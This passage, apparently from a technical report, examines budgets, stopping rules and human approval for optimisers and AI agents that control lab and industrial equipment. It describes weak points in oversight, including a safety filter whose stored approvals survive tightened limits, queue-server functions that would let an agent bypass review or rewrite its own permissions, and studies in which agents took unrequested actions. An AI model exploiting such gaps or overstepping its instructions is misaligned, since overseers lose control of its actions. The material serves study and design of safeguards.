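One remedy is to divide expected improvement by cost raised to the power ν, the share of the budget still unspent, so that cost matters less as the budget runs down. At the start ν is 1, and the cheap run scores 4 and the expensive one 2, as before. When half the budget is left, the cheap run still scores 4, but the expensive one scores 10 ÷ √5, or about 4.5, and wins. *Learning with a Budget* (2026) mentions an algorithm of this type, which moves gradually from improvement per unit cost to plain improvement. This helps only if the laboratory can still afford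 the expensive run by then. It could with a total budget of 20 units, which would leave 10, but not with a total of 5, which would leave only 2.5. Astudillo and colleagues instead plan several runs ahead within the remaining budget, and their method beat existing methods on a range of artificial and real problems.

### Stopping early

Ending a run that is going badly saves the resources it has not yet used. Vizier's median rule, defined in Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, stops a trial if its best value so far is below the median of the completed trials' running averages at the same point. Suppose a reaction's best reading after ten minutes is 41, and three earlier reactions averaged 38, 45 and 52 over their first ten minutes. The median is 45, so the rule would stop the new reaction. A second rule, described in Google's documentation, predicts the trial's final value and requests a stop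 if the trial is very unlikely to beat the best result so far.

In either case, the output is still advice. In the open-source version, OSS Vizier returns a value called "should_stop" for each trial, and the user's program has to act on it. The rules can also stop a trial that starts poorly but would have given the best result. They save less in chemistry than in computing, because a reaction stopped halfway has already used its reagents.

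A campaign can also stop early. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes ending it when no remaining run has an expected improvement large enough to justify the resources it would use. This requires a conversion rate between improvement and resources. In the paper's example, someone is willing to spend 1,000 seconds of computing to raise a model's accuracy by 0.01, or 0.00001 per second. A 600-second run is then justified only if its expected improvement is at least 0.006. If the best remaining candidate takes 600 seconds and has an expected improvement of 0.004, the campaign should end.

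They prove that, when paired with either of two suitable acquisition functions, the rule does at least as well on average as stopping after the first run, counting both the quality of the result and the cost of getting it. This is a weak guarantee, though they point out that many other combinations fail to meet it in practice. The rule ranked in the top three of seven on 21 to 28 of 35 model-tuning tasks, depending on the acquisition function and the exchange rate.

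The rule suits long campaigns better than short ones. Early predictions are unstable and can trigger a stop by mistake, so Xie and colleagues did not let any rule stop a campaign during its first 20 runs in their main experiments. A laboratory with a cap of 20 runs would have used them all before the rule could stop the campaign.

### Why the cap belongs outside the optimiser

A laboratory needs a fixed cap even with a good stopping rule. Xie and colleagues show how to choose the exchange rate so that expected spending stays within a budget, but expected spending is an average over many possible campaigns. If half of them cost €5,000 and half cost €35,000, the average is €20,000, and a laboratory with exactly €20,000 would overspend half the time. In one set of Xie and colleagues' tests, 16 of 600 trials did not stop by themselves before reaching the experimenters' cap of 200 evaluations.

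The optimiser may also have the wrong figures for how much time or material each run uses. It might estimate them from past runs, or receive them from someone who forgot to include cleaning time. If two campaigns draw on the same bottle of solvent, neither optimiser's results show how much the other has used. A cap set outside both optimisers can limit the total they take from the bottle.

Karpenter, a program that cuts the cost of Kubernetes clusters by removing or replacing underused computers, called nodes, combines a price with a cap. Karpenter's *Disruption* describes a setting called Balanced, under which the program removes a node only if the saving is large enough relative to the disruption to the pods running there. A separate disruption budget limits how many nodes it may take out at once. For a budget set as a percentage, the number is

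allowed = (total nodes × percentage, rounded up) − nodes being deleted − nodes not ready

In a group of 20 nodes with a budget of 20 per cent, the first term is 4. If two nodes are already being deleted and one is not ready, Karpenter may remove one more. Karpenter subtracts deletions by other programs as well as its own. The rounding matters in small groups. With three nodes and the default budget of 10 per cent, the first term is 0.3 rounded up to 1, which is a third of the group.

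Karpenter checks this budget itself, so a single fault could affect both its decisions and the limit on them. The application owners' pod budgets are more independent of Karpenter because Kubernetes enforces them when it handles evictions. However, according to the Kubernetes documentation, deleting a pod directly instead of requesting an eviction bypasses the budget.

### A budget also shapes the search

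Liu and colleagues tested how well their agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, chose samples under different budgets. The samples came from 28 wells, small compartments on a plate. Twenty-four held reactions that might produce a dye, using six oxidants at four strengths each, and four held controls. The team had already measured the whole plate, and a simulated instrument returned the stored measurement for a well only after the agent selected it. Each selection used one injection, meaning one run of a sample through the instrument.

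The team set nine budgets, from 1 to 28 injections, and planned three campaigns at each. Large budgets were expensive to test, so they ran only one campaign at 20 injections and one at 28, for a total of 23 campaigns. A campaign succeeded if the agent identified the well with the highest concentration of the dye, potassium permanganate.

| Injections allowed | Campaigns | Successes | Chance that a random selection includes the best well |
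|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12, 16 and 24 | 9 | 9 | 43%, 57% and 86% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, while a random order would reach it at injection 14.5 on average. At about 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours. With a budget of 8 injections, random selection would succeed in all three campaigns only about 2 per cent of the time, so the agent was probably doing better than chance. But three campaigns per budget are too few to estimate its success rate, because an agent that succeeded 70 per cent of the time would also succeed in all three about a third of the time.

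Random order is also a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The permanganate wells on this plate all produced much more dye than any other well, so a fixed rule could find the best well by testing each oxidant once at the same strength, then testing the other three strengths of the best oxidant. Based on the team's later light-absorption measurements, this rule would always reach the best well within nine injections, and would take about seven on average if it picked the first strength at random. The experiment therefore shows that the agent used the plate's structure, but it doesn't show that an AI agent was needed to choose the wells.

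More surprisingly, when the agent had 28 injections, enough to measure everything, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best well only at its 21st injection. Liu and colleagues conclude that the budget influenced how the agent searched, as well as when it had to stop. This is plausible because the agent could see its remaining budget each time it chose a well, but the conclusion rests on a single campaign. The instructions also asked for the best strength of every oxidant and a ranking of all six, so measuring the whole plate was reasonable, even though it was a slow way to find the best well.

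Setting a generous cap as a precaution may therefore slow the search. Liu and colleagues recommend stating in the campaign's objective whether speed or full coverage matters more. A laboratory could also release the budget in stages, for example 8 injections first and 20 more after a review, although nobody has tested whether this would have kept the agent on its faster search.

### When a budget protects and when it only delays harm

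Budgets work well against harm that builds up in proportion to use. A cap of twenty runs limits the solvent consumed to what twenty runs need, and an application that keeps four of its five pods can usually go on serving its users. A budget that refills gives weaker protection. If each start of a chiller wears its motor slightly and the owner allows six starts a day, the motor still wears out, only later than it would without the cap.

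A delay is useful if someone notices the problem in the meantime. Karpenter normally starts a replacement before it removes an old node, so the old node keeps running if the replacement fails. An experimental option removes the old node first. Karpenter warns that with this option, a faulty software image can make one replacement after another fail while the program keeps removing nodes "at the pace the budget allows". The budget does not count replacements that have failed to start. With a budget of one node at a time and ten minutes per removal, a group of 20 nodes is gone in 3 hours and 20 minutes. An engineer who sees the first failure can set the budget to zero, which prevents new removals but does not stop those already under way.

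Error budgets count failures instead of actions, so they would stop such a rollout sooner. But a failure has to happen before it counts. If the requests in Thurgood's example arrive evenly, a release that takes the game down completely uses up the four-week budget of 1,000 errors in about 40 minutes, and the freeze on changes starts only after that.

A single cheap action can also do serious damage. A recipe that gives off toxic gas might cost €3 in reagents and count as one run out of 20, the same as a harmless recipe. Liu and colleagues state that their checks control which actions reach the instrument, not whether an experiment is hazardous. Reducing the cap from 20 runs to 10 would make the campaign less likely to include the dangerous recipe, but that recipe could still be the first one run.

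An owner could set a penalty for dangerous actions, but an optimiser will still take them if the expected gain is large enough to outweigh it. Karpenter has separate settings for penalties and prohibitions. An application owner can raise the penalty for disrupting a pod, which makes Karpenter prefer to remove other nodes first. If the pod is running a long job that would have to start again from the beginning, the owner can instead mark it "do-not-disrupt", and Karpenter will not voluntarily remove its node, however large the saving.

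## Approval: who agrees, to what, and whether it works

An owner can require someone's approval for suggestions that are too risky to apply automatically but too useful to prohibit. For example, a laboratory might let its optimiser change reaction temperatures freely but require a chemist's approval before it uses a new solvent.

### What one "yes" can cover

An operator who clicks "approve" might be agreeing to one setting or to everything an optimiser does for the next month. Four scopes of approval are common.

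| Scope | What the operator of the cooling plant might approve | What then takes effect without another decision |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Water at 10.5 °C and fans at 60 per cent, now | Nothing else |
| A class of actions | Any water setpoint from 7 to 10 °C | Every suggestion in that range |
| A campaign | Up to 20 trials this week, with water no warmer than 11 °C | All 20 trials, whichever settings the service picks |
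| Exceptions only | Suggestions that might warm the hall above 26 °C | Everything else that passes the checks |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses three terms for a similar range. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

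The service stays in advisory mode only if a person approves each action. If the person approves something wider, the service has direct control within the limits of that approval. A wider approval, such as the approval of a campaign plan that Liu and colleagues used, can still be more careful. A chemist who spends an hour on the plan may influence the campaign more than one who approves 20 experiments with 20 clicks.

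A broad approval may not cover a changed plan. Suppose an operator approves a week of trials with the water temperature, and after six trials the service also starts varying the fan speed because that looks more promising. The objective is the same, but she never agreed to changes in fan speed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people cared whether an AI agent's action was allowed by the rules, matched what they had wanted, and could be undone. It recommends keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. In the cooling plant, the request check could do this by refusing changes to any setting that the approval does not name.

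If people approve only exceptions, the request check should pick those out rather than the service, preferably using predictions that do not come from the service. A service that underestimates the hall's temperature will not flag suggestions that would overheat the hall.

### Expiry, silence and other terms

An approval also needs terms, such as how long it lasts and how often someone can use it. *Recommendation*, part of the documentation for Kelvin's industrial control software, shows some of the choices. An optimiser or other program sends an operations engineer a recommendation, which can contain several changes to the equipment, along with graphs or other evidence. The engineer must accept or reject all the changes together.

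This all-or-nothing rule, like the similar one in NE 178, suits settings that depend on each other. It works less well for unrelated changes, because an engineer who objects to one of five must either reject them all or accept them all. If one change fails after she accepts, Kelvin's software marks the whole recommendation as failed, although other changes may have succeeded and left the plant running a combination of settings that nobody approved.

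The sender of a recommendation can give it an expiry time. If the engineer has not responded by then, the software cancels it. Without an expiry time, the recommendation stays valid indefinitely, even if conditions change. Since the sender may forget the setting or have no reason to use it, a plant would do better to set its own default expiry time. A standing approval also needs an expiry date, because permission to use any setpoint up to 10 °C may be sensible in winter but unsafe in a heatwave.

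Kelvin's software also has a closed-loop mode that accepts every recommendation automatically, whether or not the engineer responds. Other arrangements treat silence as agreement after a fixed delay, which is risky when nobody is watching. Treating silence as refusal has a drawback too, because the fallback controller has to act if the unanswered suggestion was to cool an overheating hall.

In Kelvin's system, an engineer who rejects a recommendation cannot accept it later. This does little harm because the service can send a new recommendation based on current readings. An approval, however, should be easy to withdraw.

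### A laboratory where every call needs a token

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory that enforces such terms in software. The equipment, at Duke University, traps two ions (charged particles), a calcium ion and a molecular ion containing calcium, and manipulates them with lasers. An AI agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the programs that calibrate the equipment. Because the agent writes new programs instead of choosing values for a few known settings, an owner cannot check its output against a short list of permitted ranges.

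The agent can communicate only with a safety filter. The filter passes a call to the laboratory's control software only if the call has an authorisation token, a digital permit tied to the call's exact contents. If the agent changes a single number, it needs a new token. A token from the automatic review can be used only once.

For an ordinary program, the automatic review works like this:

1. The filter scans the program for forbidden commands, such as those that could reach the operating system of the laboratory's computer.
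2. It runs the program in a simulator, which records every operation the real hardware would perform, including frequencies, voltages and pulses.
3. It compares each operation with limits that the operators have set for that particular device.
4. If every operation is within its limits, it issues a token and the program can run on the real equipment.

The filter blocks a program that exceeds a limit. It also blocks a program that uses a device without set limits and refers it to an operator, who can add limits for that device or issue a token for that one call. The filter also blocks and refers programs when the simulator is unavailable. Because the filter blocks by default, the agent cannot use a newly connected instrument until someone has considered it. If the filter relied on a list of prohibited devices instead, the agent could use the instrument until someone remembered to add it.

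Operators issue tokens by hand for sensitive actions, mainly those that could cause irreversible damage. These tokens can allow a set number of uses and remain valid across sessions, and operators can review or revoke them at any time. Operators also use them for instruments that the simulator does not cover, such as a waveform generator that the agent adjusted to cancel magnetic interference from the mains supply.

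Some equipment is off limits altogether. The filter rejects any program that operates the high-voltage line or valve of a device that releases oxygen. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms to the trap.

One kind of approval can outlast the limits it was based on. When a program passes the review, the filter stores a fingerprint of it so the agent can resubmit the identical program without another simulation. This stored approval never expires. Suppose a program runs a device at 80 per cent of full power under a limit of 90 per cent, and an operator then lowers the limit to 70 per cent. The filter does not detect the change and will still issue tokens for the program until the operator cancels the stored approval by hand.

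Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement because repeating every simulation after each change of limits would take too much computation during routine tuning. A less demanding safeguard might be to store the version of the limits with each approval. The filter would then repeat a simulation only when the agent resubmitted a program approved under an older version.

The filter protects hardware but does not check whether an experiment makes sense. It also cannot confirm that a program is safe if the program's actions depend on its measurements, because the simulator follows only one path through the program and assumes, for example, that the light detector always counts zero photons. A similar filter in a cooling plant might approve a fixed schedule of water temperatures but not a program that lowers the temperature whenever the hall reaches 26 °C, since the simulation might never reach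 that step.

The operators also improved the work in ways unrelated to tokens. They told the agent to take more measurements at each point, helped it choose a better quantity to optimise, and spotted errors in its curve fitting that would have made the results look too good. An operator who only approved calls one at a time would probably have missed these problems, because each call was harmless to the equipment.

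### The arithmetic of attention

Automatic review is attractive partly because human review takes so long. Suppose the cooling service makes a suggestion every five minutes, as BCOOLER did, and an operator needs four minutes to check the weather, the maintenance schedule and the predicted temperatures. The time she needs each hour is

12 suggestions × 4 minutes = 48 minutes

That leaves her 12 minutes an hour for the rest of her job. Over a day the reviews take 19.2 hours, or nearly two and a half eight-hour shifts. A second plant would bring the total to 96 minutes of review an hour, more than one person could do. Each suggestion would also be four minutes old when it took effect, with its replacement due a minute later.

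The owner could ask for suggestions once an hour, which would reduce the work to four minutes an hour but lose some of the benefit of frequent adjustment. She could also review only exceptions. If one suggestion in 20 needs approval, she would review about 14 a day, which would take just under an hour. Or she could spend ten seconds on each suggestion, which would take only two minutes an hour. A busy operator can start doing this without deciding to, while the procedure still requires a full review.

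### Do people catch the errors?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead an operator to make an error of omission, such as doing nothing about a warm hall because no alarm has sounded, or an error of commission, such as accepting a bad setpoint because the service suggested it. Approval is meant to prevent errors of commission.

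*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a stricter measure of automation bias than the rate of agreement: how often people abandon a correct judgment for a wrong one from the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar measure to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. These rates are fairly low, perhaps because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator who receives a finished suggestion with an "approve" button does not.

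Small details of the approval procedure can affect the result. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with help from an AI system were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A plant that lets operators accept with one click but makes them write a reason for every refusal therefore encourages acceptance. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes the problem worse.

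#### Experiments with AI agents

AI agents that use email, files and payment services constantly ask for approval, so studies of them provide recent evidence on how people respond. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

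One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and passed ten of them to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

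| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests to decide | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who reviewed every action spent about eight seconds on each and still approved two in five of the unrequested ones. Standing rules did worse, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed most decisions, and when asked later, participants approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw. Yan concludes that people stated a preference without committing themselves to a decision.

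Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as unrequested, but most people in every group allowed it, and a real user might have welcomed it. No real money or data was at risk. Yan recruited some of the people who wrote rules at a later stage and did not assign them at random, which weakens the comparison between groups.

A test with plainly dangerous commands gave a worse result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about its agent for writing and running software, reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request was replaced with a dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. An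 operator who receives a suggestion every five minutes reaches her fiftieth in just over four hours, although requests that arrive so slowly may be less tiring.

The same study tested "auto mode", in which an AI model approves or blocks each action. The model blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0 per cent). Human testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 (89.6 per cent).

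Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because agents that do not stop for approval get more work done. The testers might also have taken more care if they had been working on their own code. Even so, the test is more informative than a count of approvals.

An automatic approver can also misjudge what a user has agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having already consented. A request to "clean up" a piece of work, for example, does not authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

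#### What people do outside experiments

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, up from 93 per cent in its earlier account. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates alone are weak evidence of how carefully users read them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before it starts a task. Plans may be wrong or unwelcome more often than single commands, but users do seem willing to disagree when a decision covers a whole task.

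Many users eventually stop reviewing individual actions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which summarises Anthropic's research, reports that new users automatically approve all of the agent's actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. This could reflect justified trust, fatigue or both.

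*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is agreeing to whatever the script contains. The study covers only reported problems, so it cannot show how often approval prevented one. Its findings suggest showing the user an action's effect as well as the command. In a cooling plant, that means showing the predicted hall temperature next to the suggested setpoints.

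### Green's critique

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, an ability they mostly lack.

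People who have the right to disagree with software may do so too rarely or do so badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and they tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad algorithm easier to adopt. The agency can point to the person who makes the final decision, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. SCHUFA's argument that its customers made the decisions shows how attractive this is to a supplier.

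Green would require an agency to provide a written justification for using an algorithm and evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Public review makes sense for decisions about bail or benefits but much less sense for setting a water temperature, though the evidence requirement applies equally well to a plant.

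An owner could collect that evidence by copying the method of Anthropic's test. The request check could occasionally show the operator a suggestion known to be bad, record her answer and make sure the setting never reaches the equipment. If she refuses only 3 out of 20, the owner learns that the approvals give little protection. Operators should know about these tests, or they may stop trusting the requests.

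### The case for keeping a person's approval

People know things that nobody has put into a rule, as the BCOOLER project found. An operator may know that a pump has sounded odd since Monday. No safety limit reflects that, so her refusal could prevent harm that every automatic check would miss. Approval can only add this protection if the request reaches someone who has such knowledge and she has time to use it.

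Defenders of approval can also argue that the experiments underestimate experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work, and the other studies of that kind found much weaker evidence of bias. Green also mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

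This is a good reason not to apply the 13.6 per cent figure to a plant operator, but it does not show that she would do well. The police officers and judges in Green's examples were professionals doing their own jobs, and an operator who approves hundreds of good suggestions in a row gets little practice at spotting a bad one.

A poor reviewer catches some errors, but the review takes time, and an owner who believes that someone is checking each suggestion may set looser limits or put off buying a better sensor. A reviewer who catches one error in seven could therefore leave the plant less safe than it was without her.

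A separate argument for requiring approval is that someone should answer for what the equipment does, and a recorded approval shows who agreed. But it is fair to hold the operator responsible on the basis of that record only if she had a real chance to refuse. If she had ten seconds to decide from two numbers on a screen, the person who designed the procedure is more responsible than she is.

The evidence supports asking people to approve fewer but larger things, such as a campaign plan, the first use of unfamiliar settings or an irreversible action. It gives little support for asking them to approve every suggestion, especially when suggestions arrive every few minutes and almost all are good.

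### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its strictest requirements on systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 deals with human oversight of those systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

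- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. An optimiser with direct control could comply if its operators understood it, watched it and could overrule it. A cooling plant has no safe stopped state, so the stop button would have to hand control to the fallback controller.

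The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The requirement to be aware of automation bias offers limited protection, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

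These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain systems in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. For AI in machinery, corresponding requirements will instead be added to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

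A system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supplier that regularly updates its optimiser would therefore need to consider whether an update counts as a significant change.

Many optimisation services may fall outside Article 14. In infrastructure and regulated products, whether an AI system is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". The 2026 law defines this as a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the law's preamble, a system intended only for performance optimisation has no safety function. A service that only saves electricity in a cooling plant would therefore count only if its failure would endanger people or property. A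 learned filter that predicts whether a suggestion will overheat the hall is more likely to qualify, because its purpose is to prevent harm.

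## Automated laboratories: where the line has been drawn

A few automated laboratories have described their software in enough detail to show what it may choose, what it cannot change, who sets its limits and what happened when it ran. Two are at synchrotrons, which produce intense X-rays for studying materials, and a third is a chemistry laboratory at the University of Toronto.

A synchrotron feeds its X-rays to many separate instruments, called beamlines. Research groups usually get only a few days on one, so a poor suggestion can waste valuable time even if it damages nothing.

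### Brookhaven: several agents and one queue

The National Synchrotron Light Source II, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, has 30 beamlines, and its staff run experiments on them with open-source software called Bluesky. Each experiment follows a plan, a procedure such as moving a sample to a given position and recording a detector image. *Bluesky Queue Server for Beamline Control at NSLS-II*, by Gavrilov, Caswell and colleagues, describes the queue server, which holds the waiting plans and runs them in order. Scientists, their scripts and AI agents can submit plans to it.

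These agents need not be language models. The ones that have chosen measurements at Brookhaven are closer to the Bayesian optimiser in the cooling example. Corrao, Maffettone and colleagues (2025), in *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments*, describe how a suggestion reaches the equipment:

1. An agent suggests a measurement at one point on a sample.
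2. An adjudicator, a program under human control, receives the agents' suggestions, decides which to pass on and turns them into plans.
3. The queue server accepts only the kinds of measurement that people have put on its list.
4. The beamline runs the plan only if its safety interlocks allow it. These are protective systems that can, for example, keep the beam off while a door is open.

The adjudicator and the queue server together act as the request check. The agents cannot operate the interlocks and have no information about how to send them commands. Scientists can inspect the agents' outputs, add their own plans to the queue and decide whether an agent may suggest measurements or only report its analysis.

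### When agents disagree

Brookhaven first settled conflicts by rank. In *Self-driving Multimodal Studies at User Facilities*, Maffettone, Campbell and colleagues (2023) used two beamlines at once to study a copper–titanium alloy whose composition varied across a silicon wafer. They cut the wafer in half so that each beamline had a matching piece. One beamline used X-ray diffraction, which shows how atoms are arranged over long distances, and took about 30 seconds per measurement. The other used X-ray absorption, which shows the immediate surroundings of one element's atoms, and took about seven minutes.

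An agent reading one beamline's data could act as a "monarch" over the other beamline, the "subject", where the agent's suggestions took priority. The diffraction agent used this priority once an hour. The absorption agent, which received new data much more slowly, used its priority in every round.

Ranking plans determines which runs first, but it does not detect duplicate measurement requests from different agents or show whether a plan is worth running. Maffettone and colleagues therefore proposed adjudicators, which would coordinate agents better than a simple priority queue and give people another place to intervene. By 2025 Brookhaven was using adjudicators to remove duplicate requests. Bluesky's documentation now says they "gatekeep the Queue Server". *Bluesky and Photon Beamline Integration Challenges in AI/ML-Driven Experimental Facilities* (Rakitin, 2026) gives them the more ambitious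 job of picking the best suggestion.

Picking the best suggestion is harder than removing duplicates because agents may not score suggestions on the same scale. Suppose the diffraction agent gives one point on a wafer a score of 0.9 and the absorption agent gives another point a score of 12. The scores come from separate models of different data, so comparing them is meaningless. The adjudicator needs a further rule, such as alternating between agents, favouring one agent or asking a scientist, and whoever writes that rule may influence the experiment more than any single agent does.

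### Allowed measurements in the wrong places

Corrao and colleagues ran a larger experiment with two nearly identical wafers, each coated with aluminium, nickel and platinum in proportions that varied across the surface. Mapping a 60 mm circle as finely as the beam allowed would have taken about two days by diffraction and four months by absorption, so they needed a way to choose which points to measure.

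Because diffraction was much faster, the team let only the diffraction agent add measurements, and it added them to both beamlines' queues. This gave it direct control within limits. They set the absorption agent only to report, which put it in advisory mode. Changing a setting would have reversed the agents' roles.

The software passed requests between the beamlines and processed data as it arrived, but the agents chose their measurements badly. They kept returning to areas that already looked valuable, so they took many measurements near the wafer's edge and few in other regions. The team also measured the wafer on a conventional grid, and their later analysis used absorption data from 49 evenly spaced positions and diffraction data from 1,876 points about 1.2 mm apart.

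The checks did not rule out those measurements, because each was of an allowed kind and a point close to an earlier one is not an exact duplicate. An adjudicator would have had to examine the pattern across many requests to catch the fault.

People had caught a different fault in the earlier copper–titanium experiment. Maffettone and colleagues had trained some neural networks on simulated data, and the real sample was unlike anything in that data. The scientists saw this when they plotted a network's predictions, and they barred that agent from adding to the queue. They could do so because they saw the agent's analysis as well as its requests. Someone who only approved measurements one at a time would have had less information.

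After the aluminium–nickel–platinum experiment, Corrao and colleagues built a simulated version of the diffraction set-up to improve agents without using beamline time. Their revised agent draws points at random, with higher-scoring points more likely, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, which spreads the measurements out. They ran the agent, random selection and a grid ten times each on a simulated wafer with 16,084 points. With 5 per cent of the points measured, the agent's maps were 98.9 per cent accurate on average, compared with 96.6 per cent for random selection and 95.9 per cent for the grid. The simulation supplied the correct label for every measured point, so it tested the agent's choice of points but not the error-prone analysis that precedes that choice at a real beamline.

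Corrao and colleagues recommend full autonomy only for well-understood systems. They suggest more human intervention for experiments such as reactions with flowing gas at changing temperatures, where electrical and chemical hazards add to the risk. Wherever an agent can move equipment, they call for engineering controls against collisions, such as motor limits that a person has checked.

### Other ways into the queue server

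The adjudicator protects a beamline only if agents have to go through it. The queue server offers 45 functions to the programs that connect to it, and Gavrilov and colleagues describe several that an agent should probably not have. One runs a plan immediately, without queuing it. Another uploads a script that can add new plans and devices. A third uploads the file that defines each user group's permissions, so an agent with access to this function could change its own permissions.

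In the set-up intended for secure use, a web server authenticates each user and allows them only chosen functions. A laboratory can then give an agent only the functions it needs to add plans and read results. In the simpler set-up, programs connect directly over a local network without authentication. Gavrilov and colleagues consider this suitable for small experiments where physical access to the equipment is restricted, but it cannot give agents and scientists different rights.

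A command to stop the queue lets the current plan finish. Separate commands pause or abort a running plan, and staff need to know which command they are using if a motor is moving towards a detector.

Some optimisers at Brookhaven have a narrower job and do not need an adjudicator. Rakitin describes Blop, a software library that can align a beamline's mirrors and lenses. A user chooses which motors it may move, what it should measure after each move and what counts as a good result. Blop then carries out its own suggestions by controlling those motors directly. In 2023 it cut the time for an alignment involving six settings at one beamline from more than an hour to five minutes. At another beamline it halved the time needed to align the focusing lenses.

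Alignment suits direct control because a good result is easy to measure and a poor setting is usually easy to reverse. It is harder to quantify which part of an unfamiliar material deserves attention. The Brookhaven team plans to make Blop one of the agents in the larger framework, and to focus on developing that framework after releasing Blop 1.0.

### Beamline 5.3.1: a person reads each plan

At beamline 5.3.1 of the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in Berkeley, California, users can describe an experiment in ordinary language. *Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (2026) explains how an AI agent turns that description into a plan. The agent runs on Osprey, a framework for using AI agents in the control systems of large scientific facilities. In the trials, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the plans.

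The agent can build plans only from predefined operations, which the paper calls capabilities. One of them, "scan", moves a motor from a start value to a stop value in a set number of steps and records detector readings at each step. Each capability has a description that lists its parameters and their valid ranges, and separate code that runs it on a particular beamline. The agent chooses the operations, their order and their parameters, then submits the plan to a Bluesky queue server rather than sending commands to the motors itself.

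Wang and colleagues' agent in the ion-trap laboratory writes new programs, so their safety filter has to simulate each one. The software at beamline 5.3.1 can compare a few named parameters with known limits, which is much simpler. However, the beamline's agent cannot run an experiment that needs an operation nobody has defined.

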